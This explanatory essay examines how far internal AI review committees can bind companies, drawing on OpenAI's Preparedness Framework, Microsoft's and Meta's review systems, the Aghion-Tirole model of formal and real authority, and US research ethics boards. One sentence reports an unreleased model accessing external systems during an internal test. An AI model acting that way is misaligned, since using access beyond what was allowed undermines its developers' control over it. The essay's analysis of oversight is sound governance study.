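# Internal AI risk committees: how far can a company's own reviewers bind it?

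## What does an internal AI review committee do, and how can it fail?

An internal AI review committee is a group inside a company, or appointed by it, that examines an AI project or model for risk before the company decides whether to go ahead. It may be called an ethics board, responsibility council or safety advisory group, among other names. Some committees consist of employees who review projects on top of their normal jobs. Others bring in outsiders whom the company pays for a few meetings a year. Examples in *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) include Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, and a review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

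Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the usual arrangement in *RAI Risk Committee* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). The committee sets the procedure for decisions about AI, then approves and monitors individual projects. Its members bring expertise in ethics, law, software and the field where the company will use the system. CSIRO recommends at least one external member, or a wholly external committee, to guard against conflicts of interest.

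An internal review committee has a serious conflict of interest because the company creates it, chooses its members, controls most of what they see, and can usually close it down. It is far from obvious that such a committee can stop the company from doing something profitable.

### One release, from test results to launch

A hypothetical company has finished training a new model and wants to launch it in three weeks. It follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI tests its models for severe dangers. The staff and numbers in this example are invented.

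A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, written down in advance, that trigger stronger precautions. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can still launch a model that crosses this threshold, but it must add safeguards. The debate then turns to residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scorecard of these policies, gives OpenAI credit for using residual risk in its launch decisions.

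The testing team first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to find out the most that an attacker could get out of it. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold, and the imaginary model exceeds that score on two of the four tests. The team sends the results in a Capabilities Report to the review committee, which has seven senior members from research, security, law and policy. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as trials with human experts. Because the results are split, it asks for an expert trial, which takes a week. It then finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

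A Safeguards Report comes next. It lists the ways someone could do severe harm with the model, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, an estimate of residual risk, and any notable gaps. Suppose the company hired people to attack the model and they got past its filters in 3 attempts out of 100. The residual risk depends on that rate, but also on how many people would try, whether the company's monitoring would catch the ones who got through, and how much damage a single success could do. Nobody at the company can measure the last three well, so the committee has to use judgement.

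The committee may now recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. It proposes limiting access to vetted customers for the first month. The head of product, who has promised everyone else the launch date, takes the matter to the chief executive. This is escalation, which means sending a disputed case or concern to someone with more authority. Reviewers can escalate too, for instance to the board of directors. The chief executive reads a two-page summary and approves a launch to all customers on the original date. This is an override, a decision by someone higher up to act against the reviewers' conclusion. If she puts her name and reasons on record so others can examine them later, it is a documented override. On launch day the company publishes a system card, the report on testing and safeguards that a developer releases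 with a model. Under this company's rules, the card need not mention the disagreement.

The chief executive could do all this because the committee was advisory, meaning that the decision-maker could ignore its conclusion. (OpenAI's advisory group likewise makes recommendations, and its leadership decides.) A committee with a veto can stop a project that others want to go ahead, as research ethics boards can with experiments on people. A decision or rule is binding if the company cannot act against it without breaking the law or its procedures. A veto is often binding, but a company can write one into its procedures and delete it a month later, so the strength of a veto depends on who can change the document that grants it.

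Three weeks before launch is also rather late to begin a review, because a committee that meets only then has no say over the months in which staff have already been using the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. The ambitious form of such documentation is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, which aviation and nuclear power already use.

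### Blocking too much and approving everything

CSIRO notes that companies typically require review for all their AI projects but often lack people with the right expertise. Time can also be short. If a firm has 200 projects a year and its committee meets twice a month for two hours, each project gets about fourteen minutes.

A conscientious committee will send many projects back with questions, which creates a queue. Teams with deadlines then look for ways around it. They can describe a new system as a minor update, call a launch a preview, or ask for review so late that refusal would be very disruptive. They may also stop writing down their doubts, since written doubts bring projects to the committee's attention. The committee's strictness then affects only the teams that still come to it. How easily teams can avoid review depends a good deal on who classifies their projects. Under OpenAI's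 framework, a minor update needs review only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. When it is unclear whether an update needs review, OpenAI's advisory group decides, not the team that built the model.

A committee can also get through 200 projects by becoming a rubber stamp, approving each one whatever the evidence. This can happen without bad faith. Fourteen minutes is not long enough to find a flaw that the project team has missed, and a reviewer who has found nothing has little ground for saying no. A rubber stamp may even be worse than no committee, because other teams may rely on it and assess risks less thoroughly themselves. Schuett and colleagues make this point about committees that help with risk assessment, and the problem is serious when the committee can manage only a quick check.

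Remedies for one failure tend to worsen the other. A company that hears complaints about delay will shorten the review or exempt more projects, and after a scandal it will lengthen the review or exempt fewer. Hiring more reviewers helps with both failures. Reviewing fewer, riskier projects also helps, but someone then has to choose them.

### Why companies want room to move

Executives have respectable reasons for not binding themselves. One is that the dangers change, so a committee bound to a three-year-old list of them would spend its time on the wrong ones. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it made AI's ability to speed up AI research its own tracked category and removed persuasion from the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was working on another version that August, after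 an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test.

Test results are also uncertain. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. The company's automated tests measure abilities only indirectly, so its reviewers weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. A fixed rule, such as stopping any model that scores above 60, would be easier to enforce, but it would stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through.

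Deadlines and competitors can also put pressure on a committee's review. OpenAI gave faster releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests, with occasional slower, deeper studies. It also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

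All of this is reasonable, but it weakens a promise to stop. Such a promise is useful to other people because it holds even when the company would rather continue. If the company may also decide whether circumstances are exceptional, the people who want an exception will be the ones judging it, and they will do so when the most money is at stake. Outsiders cannot easily tell a good reason from an excuse, since the company presents either one as a revised document with an explanation. This tension is common to developers' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the features these policies share. They include commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the company has protections ready, as well as intentions to update the policy from time to time.

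### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier examine how much of this a company can fix by designing the committee well. They use "ethics board" to mean any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and they group the decisions a company faces in setting one up into five categories.

A committee's responsibilities might include advising the board of directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping with risk assessments, checking how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethical principles, or acting as a contact for whistleblowers. The committee can be a separate legal entity under contract or a group of employees. Employees get information more easily and understand how the company really works, but management can disband their committee at will, and they have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. Membership rules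 cover how members are appointed and removed, how many there are, what expertise they need, how many hours they work and what they are paid. Schuett and colleagues hold that a company should not be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions, and that a committee will be more independent if it picks its own future members.

Under decision-making, Schuett and colleagues include the size of the majority required, the quorum, who may call a meeting and who receives the minutes. They warn that too high a quorum or majority could bias a committee towards inaction. A deadlocked committee blocks a launch that needs its approval, but lets it through if launches go ahead unless the committee objects. Resources, the last of the five, are money, information and access to outside experts. A company may withhold material, delay it, or bury the important page in a long document, so they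 suggest that committees gather some information for themselves and check one source against another.

Schuett and colleagues lean towards making a committee's decisions binding. They expect committees with binding powers to be more effective at reducing risk, and they regard such powers as a more credible sign that the company means what it promises. But they expect many companies to refuse because it would weaken their own control, and they note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. They think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal group's decisions legally binding. Even under a contract, an external group cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach. A contract could also provide for overrides, for instance by letting the board of directors reverse a decision by the same majority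 as the committee's. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on whether to remove or keep posts, not on AI releases.

The paper argues for these claims but doesn't compare outcomes at companies with and without binding committees, which it could hardly have done with a single example. It also names other ways a committee can exert pressure: members can publish their advice or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. All of these depend on somebody outside the committee finding out and caring.

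### Formal and real authority

People with the right to decide may know too little to use it, and an adviser they trust may effectively be in charge. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a model on this observation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. Their opening example is the corporation, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

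The model has two parties, a superior who holds the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates and recommends. Here the superior can represent the company's leaders and the subordinate its reviewers. The available options all look alike to anyone who has not investigated, and some are bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than choose blindly. The leaders learn everything about the options with probability E and otherwise learn nothing. The reviewers learn everything with probability e.

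Informed leaders choose what they like best, and the recommendation makes no difference. If the leaders are ignorant and the reviewers are not, the leaders follow the advice, for fear of choosing something worse. If both are ignorant, nothing happens. The reviewers' advice therefore decides the case with probability (1 − E)e. The same term appears in the leaders' expected payoff:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

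B is the value the leaders get from their own favourite option. They can expect a fraction α of that value from the reviewers' favourite, where α is above 0 and at most 1. A higher α means the two sides agree more. The last term, g(E), is the burden on the leaders of informing themselves.

Suppose two companies have purely advisory committees with the same charter, and the reviewers in each understand the case 80 per cent of the time. If one company's leaders are busy and understand it 30 per cent of the time, the committee's advice decides 56 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.8). If the other company's leaders study hard and understand it 90 per cent of the time, the advice decides 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8).

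| | Leaders decide on their own knowledge | Reviewers' advice decides | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.3, e = 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| E = 0.9, e = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| E = 0.9, e = 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The bottom row drops the simplifying assumption that e stays at 0.8. In the full model, reviewers choose how hard to work, and they work less when they expect the leaders to make up their own minds. If the burden of effort rises with its square, reviewers who reach an e of 0.8 in the first company will reach only about 0.11 in the second, where their advice will decide about one case in a hundred.

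Aghion and Tirole's model also applies one level down, where a committee with a veto is the superior and the product team is the subordinate. The committee has formal authority, but it will approve what the team proposes unless it informs itself. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with more subordinates pays less attention to each, and that she is more likely to rubber-stamp a decision the more urgent it is. They mention outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only once it is finished. A committee that first hears of an AI model three weeks before launch is in much the same position.

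A veto can also discourage teams from sharing information. In the model, a subordinate gains from helping the superior learn only if the share of his benefit he expects from her choice exceeds his own chance of being informed. A team with an 80 per cent chance of being informed (e = 0.8) would volunteer what it knows only if it expected to keep more than 80 per cent of its benefit. This resembles the problem of a committee that blocks so much that teams avoid it. Where the two sides want nearly the same thing, formal authority can instead encourage people to share.

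Several assumptions in Aghion and Tirole's model matter when the decision is about a dangerous AI model. Knowledge is all or nothing, whereas real reviewers mostly have partial and disputed evidence. When nobody knows anything, nothing is done, but a company with an announced launch date is more likely to launch by default, and the 0.14 in the table's top row would then be AI models released with nobody informed about them. Uninformed leaders follow advice because, on average, they lose nothing by it. Aghion and Tirole point out that the result depends on this: if one option could do real damage, leaders could withhold approval until the subordinate had shown them evidence that the proposal was not that option. The payoffs also leave out harm to outsiders, so a high figure for the reviewers is good news for the public only if the reviewers care about the public.

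The basic model also leaves out pressure on reviewers. Its subordinate earns a fixed wage and recommends what he prefers, and nobody threatens his job. A real reviewer who thinks a release is dangerous but fears for her position may recommend it anyway, and the formula would count her advice as having decided the outcome. Measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates has the same problem. Aghion and Tirole suggest such a count but warn that it must be corrected for self-censorship, because people don't make proposals they expect to be rejected. They also suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefited from past decisions, and looking at whom others in the organisation try to court.

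## How do companies choose which projects to review, and do they refuse any?

A committee with 48 hours of meetings a year can review 200 projects for about fourteen minutes each, or use triage to spend nearly two and a half hours on each of 20. In triage, staff check every project quickly, let most go ahead under standard rules, and send a few to the full committee.

Someone has to sort projects for review early, when nobody knows much about them, and usually works from a short form. The form might ask a factual question, such as whether the system will affect who gets a loan, or one that requires judgement, such as whether the project raises novel risks. A looming launch date may influence that judgement. The company also has to decide how to handle doubtful cases and whether anyone will recheck projects that got only a quick review.

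The rule for choosing which projects to review can matter more than the committee's powers, because a committee can't veto a project it never sees. Suppose one company's rule sends half of its dangerous projects to a committee that recognises 90 per cent of those it reviews and can veto them. The company stops 45 per cent of its dangerous projects (0.5 × 0.9). A second company's rule sends 90 per cent of its dangerous projects to a committee that also recognises 90 per cent of those it reviews, but can only advise. If the leaders follow its warnings 70 per cent of the time, the company stops about 57 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7).

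To catch that many, however, the second company may have to send its committee 80 projects instead of 20. The committee would then have 36 minutes for each and would probably start to miss problems. Sorting mistakes are also hard to find. When the committee approves a bad project, its minutes record who was involved, but a project wrongly put on the light track leaves a form with the wrong box ticked, which nobody has a reason to reopen until something goes wrong.

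### Microsoft's "sensitive uses"

Microsoft's system grew out of an advisory committee. Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016 to bring together Microsoft's experts on AI, ethics, law and policy. According to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, one of its working groups proposed criteria in 2017 for classifying an AI application as a "sensitive use", which would need a special review before deployment. In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent department that took over those reviews. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the office. Aether now mainly advises senior leaders, the office and engineering teams on new problems.

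The criteria have hardly changed. In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft listed three, any one of which triggers a review. A case is sensitive if the foreseeable use or misuse of the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides which patients get healthcare first would qualify, as would cameras in public places where people might want to protest. The history on Horvitz's website gives the threshold as a "significant probability" of such harm. Under the 2023 wording it is enough that the harm "could" happen, so an employee who applies that wording has to report more projects.

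Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the company's Office of Responsible AI also defines a list of restricted uses and updates it from time to time. Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a use in a restricted category. A project can therefore end at the sorting stage without any committee meeting to review it.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for other organisations, follows one case through the process. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and identifying prisoners as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three through a central tool, and the requests went to the local Responsible AI Champ. Managers nominate champs to advise colleagues on top of a full-time job, and Microsoft describes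 their role as informing decision-makers, not policing them. A champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team, then looks for a similar past case as a guide. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to the next level of review.

These three cases went up to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group, which judged each separately. It would not support the use in traffic stops because neither the technology nor the rules and practices around it were mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. It allowed a trial version for the prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, and that the customer trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

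Under that arrangement, harder cases could go to the main Aether Committee and then to the Senior Leadership Team. By 2023 the Office of Responsible AI had its own Sensitive Uses team, which ran the reviews and consulted a panel of experts from across the company on the most novel or high-impact cases. The panel advises, and the team then issues requirements the project must meet to move forward. According to Microsoft's training material, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel matters.

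The executives who run the business therefore have formal authority over the hardest cases. The office probably has real authority over the hundreds of cases those executives never hear about. None of these accounts explains what happens when a product head rejects one of the office's requirements. In its first transparency report, in 2024, Microsoft described a related review for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), in which senior experts and product teams "agree on" further safeguards. This wording suggests that the experts negotiate safeguards more than they impose them.

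Reviewers often approve a launch with conditions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives the example of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. The reviewers worried that the draft might not match the radiologist's findings. To meet their requirements, the product team kept the feature off by default and blocked any draft from entering a patient's record until the radiologist signed off on it.

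### 1,900 cases and no count of refusals

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026, has the newest figures. The table lists them alongside the earlier counts.

| Period | Sensitive-use cases | Generative AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2023 | almost 150 | – |
| 2024 | – | more than 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | nearly 2,500 |
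| July 2019 to June 2026 | more than 1,900 | – |

Sensitive-use cases rose from about 14 a month to about 38, and generative AI cases nearly doubled, from about 108 a month to about 208. Dividing the first count by the second would not give the share of projects that get the closer review, because some products can appear in both counts and sensitive-use reviews also cover non-generative AI. More than 30 per cent of the latest sensitive-use cases involved AI agents or similar systems, which carry out tasks with some independence. One was Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft reviewed because it can send a user's emails and arrange meetings. In practice, then, the three criteria seem to extend to new kinds of product.

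To cope with the volume, Microsoft has automated part of the sorting for generative AI. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the project a set of requirements. This is sensible because non-experts can answer factual questions, and the answers are harder to slant. Microsoft says it also added quality controls to check that the assessments suit the projects. The most useful figure for judging the system would be how often those controls find a project with the wrong requirements, but the report's chapter on releases doesn't include it.

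The release chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports don't give the number of projects that reviewers refused, that teams withdrew, or that executives launched against the reviewers' advice. They also don't show how many cases reached the expert panel. Microsoft has acknowledged turning some projects down, but outsiders can't tell whether the number is closer to 5 or 500 out of 1,900, and those figures would suggest very different programmes.

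Even a published count of refusals could understate a committee's influence. A strict committee might refuse few projects because staff hold back proposals they expect it to reject, the kind of self-censorship Aghion and Tirole warn about. Customers can also withdraw before a company formally refuses. In the facial recognition case, the agency decided not to pursue the traffic-stop plan after Microsoft explained its objections, so the plan may not be counted as a refusal.

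### Meta's product teams and the 90 per cent

A 2020 order from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of new and changed products before launch and document the results. The order does not require reviews of other risks, but Meta's reviewers also looked at these, including harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. An update could not go out to billions of users until the reviewers had approved it.

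That was the old system, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond's (2025) report for the US broadcaster NPR. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but the product team could decide to involve them if a project carried new risks or the team wanted more feedback. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report by the news site The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

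Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The low-risk claim fits poorly with the documents, in which Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The change would be smaller in the European Union, where Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data. EU law requires the company to police its platforms more strictly.

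Former employees disagreed about how bad this was. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks, but he still saw room for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in the time available. She added that people must still check the systems.

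Meta's plan is much like Microsoft's new routing in that both rely on a questionnaire and software, but they differ in who decides that a case is unusual. Microsoft requires its employees to report anything that meets the three criteria, whether or not they want advice. Under Meta's plan, the team that wants to launch the product would decide whether to ask for a human reviewer, and it would have little reason to.

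Audits could make up for this if Meta checks enough decisions. Suppose that 5 of the 180 projects on the light track in the earlier example should have gone to the committee. An auditor who picks 18 at random has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Picking 90 raises the chance to about 97 per cent, but by then the company has given up much of the time it saved. If auditors know which kinds of project are most likely to go wrong, they can do better by concentrating on those.

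By March 2026 the new approach was in place. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) describes AI as part of the core of the company's review programme. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, had told staff a year earlier that the changes would simplify decisions. The AI system finds the legal requirements that apply, fills in documents in advance, and looks for problems while a product is still in development. Protti says teams now deal with concerns faster and more accurately, and the system strengthens expert decisions. Catching a problem in development would be much better than a committee first hearing of it three weeks before launch. The claim about accuracy is harder to assess without error rates from the audits.

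More human review is no guarantee either, as Meta's rules for its chatbots showed. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages, allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the US privacy group EPIC, stresses that Meta made changes only after news outlets had reported on its chatbots' sexual conversations with minors.

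Senior people in several departments had already received the rules, so better triage would not have helped here. It isn't clear whether the approvers read the passages and accepted them or missed them among 200 pages. A document like this needs much closer reading than a single new feature, because one approval affects a very large number of conversations.

### Projects that companies turned down

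The best public evidence of refusals is several years old. Reuters (2021) interviewed the AI ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM about projects their committees had refused or restricted.

The most expensive of these refusals was probably at Google. In September 2020 its cloud-computing unit considered building AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. The unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. In October its ethics committee, a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, and it now told staff to skip all deals related to creditworthiness until someone had solved the problem.

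That last step turned a refusal into a general rule, so sales staff could now turn such clients away without asking the committee. The committee's counterpart in sales had also been eager for a general ruling, perhaps because it is better to be refused before spending weeks on a client. The billions at stake were the expected size of the whole market, and nobody knows what share Google would have won. The committee also told the sales team that the unit aimed to develop credit products someday, so Google was postponing the business rather than giving it up.

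Google also held back AI that reads emotions. In 2020 its Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ruled against new services of this kind, partly because people in different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea, a committee in the cloud unit, then stopped a photo-sorting tool from adding 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. It also put the tool's four existing categories (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) under review, although Google had offered them since 2015. Reuters gives no figure for what these decisions cost.

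Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, an IBM board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client that wanted facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. The board concluded that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. Reuters doesn't report how much money the refusal cost IBM. The amount may have been small, because six months later IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service altogether.

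Microsoft restricted Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a person's voice from a short sample. The product could restore speech to people who have lost it, but it could also help someone fake a politician's words. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith before approving a full release in February 2021. Microsoft had to verify that the person whose voice it copied had consented, and a team with specially trained staff had to approve each purchase. The review and restrictions caused a long delay and perhaps lost Microsoft some customers, though it later named AT&T and the insurer Progressive as users.

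In *Governing AI*, Microsoft also describes an outright refusal. A California police department wanted real-time facial recognition on the body cameras and dashboard cameras of officers on patrol. After a sensitive-use review, Microsoft judged this premature and turned down the deal, whose value it did not give. The case closely resembles the traffic-stop case in the training unit. If they are the same case, Microsoft has described it both as a refusal and as a customer's change of mind.

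These cases show that internal committees sometimes refuse paying customers. The evidence is limited because the people who ran the committees chose which examples to give the press. The refused projects were client deals and product features, which a company can lose without changing its plans. None was a flagship launch on the scale of Google's later chatbot Bard. Executives or department heads sat on several of the panels, so some of these decisions were management restraining itself, and they are little evidence of whether reviewers could stop a determined chief executive.

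Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent committees might be better than any other solution, but thought they were unrealistic. Bill Foster, a US congressman, said that when companies are asked to give up profits for society's sake, they ask about their shareholders and competitors. He thought the answer was regulation that applied to all companies.

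The chapters on releases in Microsoft's reports for 2025 and 2026 give examples of restrictions but name no project that was refused. They follow seven products or product groups through review in detail. All seven launched, some with limits. Copilot Health, which can draw on a user's medical records to answer health questions, opened in May 2026 only to selected adults in the United States. The team found that the image generator MAI-Image-1 sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

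## What do research ethics boards do with a legal veto?

American law gives institutional review boards, or IRBs, a veto that their own institutions cannot take away. These boards review research on human beings before it begins. Congress began requiring them in 1974, two years after a news report exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service had been observing hundreds of Black men, some with syphilis and some without, since 1932. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men who were ill. Most boards today belong to the universities and hospitals whose research they review, so they face much the same conflict of interest as a company's internal committee.

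Research ethics boards get their powers mainly from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that 20 federal departments and agencies apply to research they carry out or pay for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Neither set of rules usually covers a private company's experiment on its own customers.

### A veto that works in one direction

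*Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, allows a research ethics board to approve a study, require changes first, or disapprove it. If the board disapproves a study, it must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and it may send someone to watch the research. It can suspend a study if the researchers break the board's conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. The researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal agency must receive the reasons for a suspension.

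A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information but not take part in its review. A majority of members must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present must vote for the study, so a tied vote blocks it. On a five-member board, three people can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study.

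The most important provision for company committees is section 46.112. It allows officials of the institution to stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. A dean can cancel a study she finds distasteful, but she can't rescue one because it would bring in a large grant. The FDA's version, in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*, is the same. If an AI company worked this way, its chief executive could hold back any model the review committee had cleared but could not launch one it had refused. (OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can decide against its advisory group in either direction.)

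A one-way rule makes sense when a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. But nobody at the institution can correct an overcautious board, so some good studies will never happen.

The institution also can't remove section 46.112, because only the federal government can change it. The head of a federal agency, who is outside the institution that wants to do the research, can in effect override the section by waiving the Common Rule for particular research. The agency must normally give advance notice, publish it, and explain how the waiver fits the ethical principles behind the regulations.

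The veto still has gaps. Section 46.112 requires approval by "an IRB", which need not be the one that rejected the study, and critics have complained that companies take rejected studies to more accommodating boards. Under HHS's text, a board must also exclude from the risks of the research the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, such as its effects on public policy. If 50 volunteers tried out a very persuasive chatbot, the board would consider what might happen to them, but not what might happen to an electorate once a company sold the chatbot to political campaigns. For most dangerous AI systems, the effects of later use matter far more than the effects on study participants.

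### Studies that skip the full board

Research boards also have to triage, and the Common Rule does this by category. Exempt research includes anonymous surveys, taste tests and most studies of ordinary teaching methods. It also includes brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles in a noisy room. A few exempt categories still need a limited review, mainly of privacy.

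GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) notes that federal guidance recommends that institutions have someone other than the researcher decide whether a study is exempt, and that this person know the regulations well. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, investigates federal programmes for Congress.) Meta's plan for automated risk review, by contrast, left a similar choice to the product team.

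Other studies get an expedited review, in which the chair or one experienced member can act for the whole board. These studies must be of a kind on a published federal list and carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or a routine medical examination. Minor changes to approved studies also qualify. The single reviewer can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can disapprove it.

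Under the Common Rule's expedited review, a single reviewer can approve a study, and only the full board can reject it. This protects researchers from one hostile reviewer, but it also makes approval easier than rejection. If the reviewer thinks a study on the list of eligible categories is riskier than its category suggests, the board has to keep a record of her reasons. The Common Rule requires only that boards have a way to tell all their members about expedited approvals. A company that copied this arrangement would want to check a sample of those approvals.

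### A fake device and three real boards

A legal veto is only useful if the board can recognise a bad study. GAO tested whether boards could do so in an undercover operation between January 2008 and March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes how GAO's investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk". According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators based it on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

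Investigators with no medical training sent a proposed surgical study to three independent boards, which are private and sit outside the organisations whose research they review. Two of the boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up on them. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. In later interviews, an employee of one of these boards called the proposal "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had seen at that board.

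The third board told the company to rewrite its consent form so that a ten-year-old could read it, then approved the study by seven votes to none. In its minutes, it called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance. The board also never saw the animal results.

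The third board was Coast, according to PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*. Data presented at the hearing showed that Coast had reviewed 356 proposals over five years and rejected one. Its revenue had more than doubled since 2004, to $9.3 million in 2008. Congressman Bart Stupak accused it of caring more about its finances than about patients. According to BioWorld, Coast replied that no real sponsor had ever defrauded it and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Coast soon agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

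Three boards are too few to estimate how many others would have approved the study. GAO also chose boards with relatively light paperwork, which may have made it more likely to pick careless ones. But all three had the same formal authority, and two used it well. The third had a veto, a quorum and minutes, but relied on the applicant for every fact that mattered. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior who doesn't investigate loses real authority to whoever writes the proposal.

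None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career. Even a conscientious committee may be much better at spotting weak arguments than false documents. An AI company's reviewers have a similar weakness if they read the product team's summary of its tests without running any themselves.

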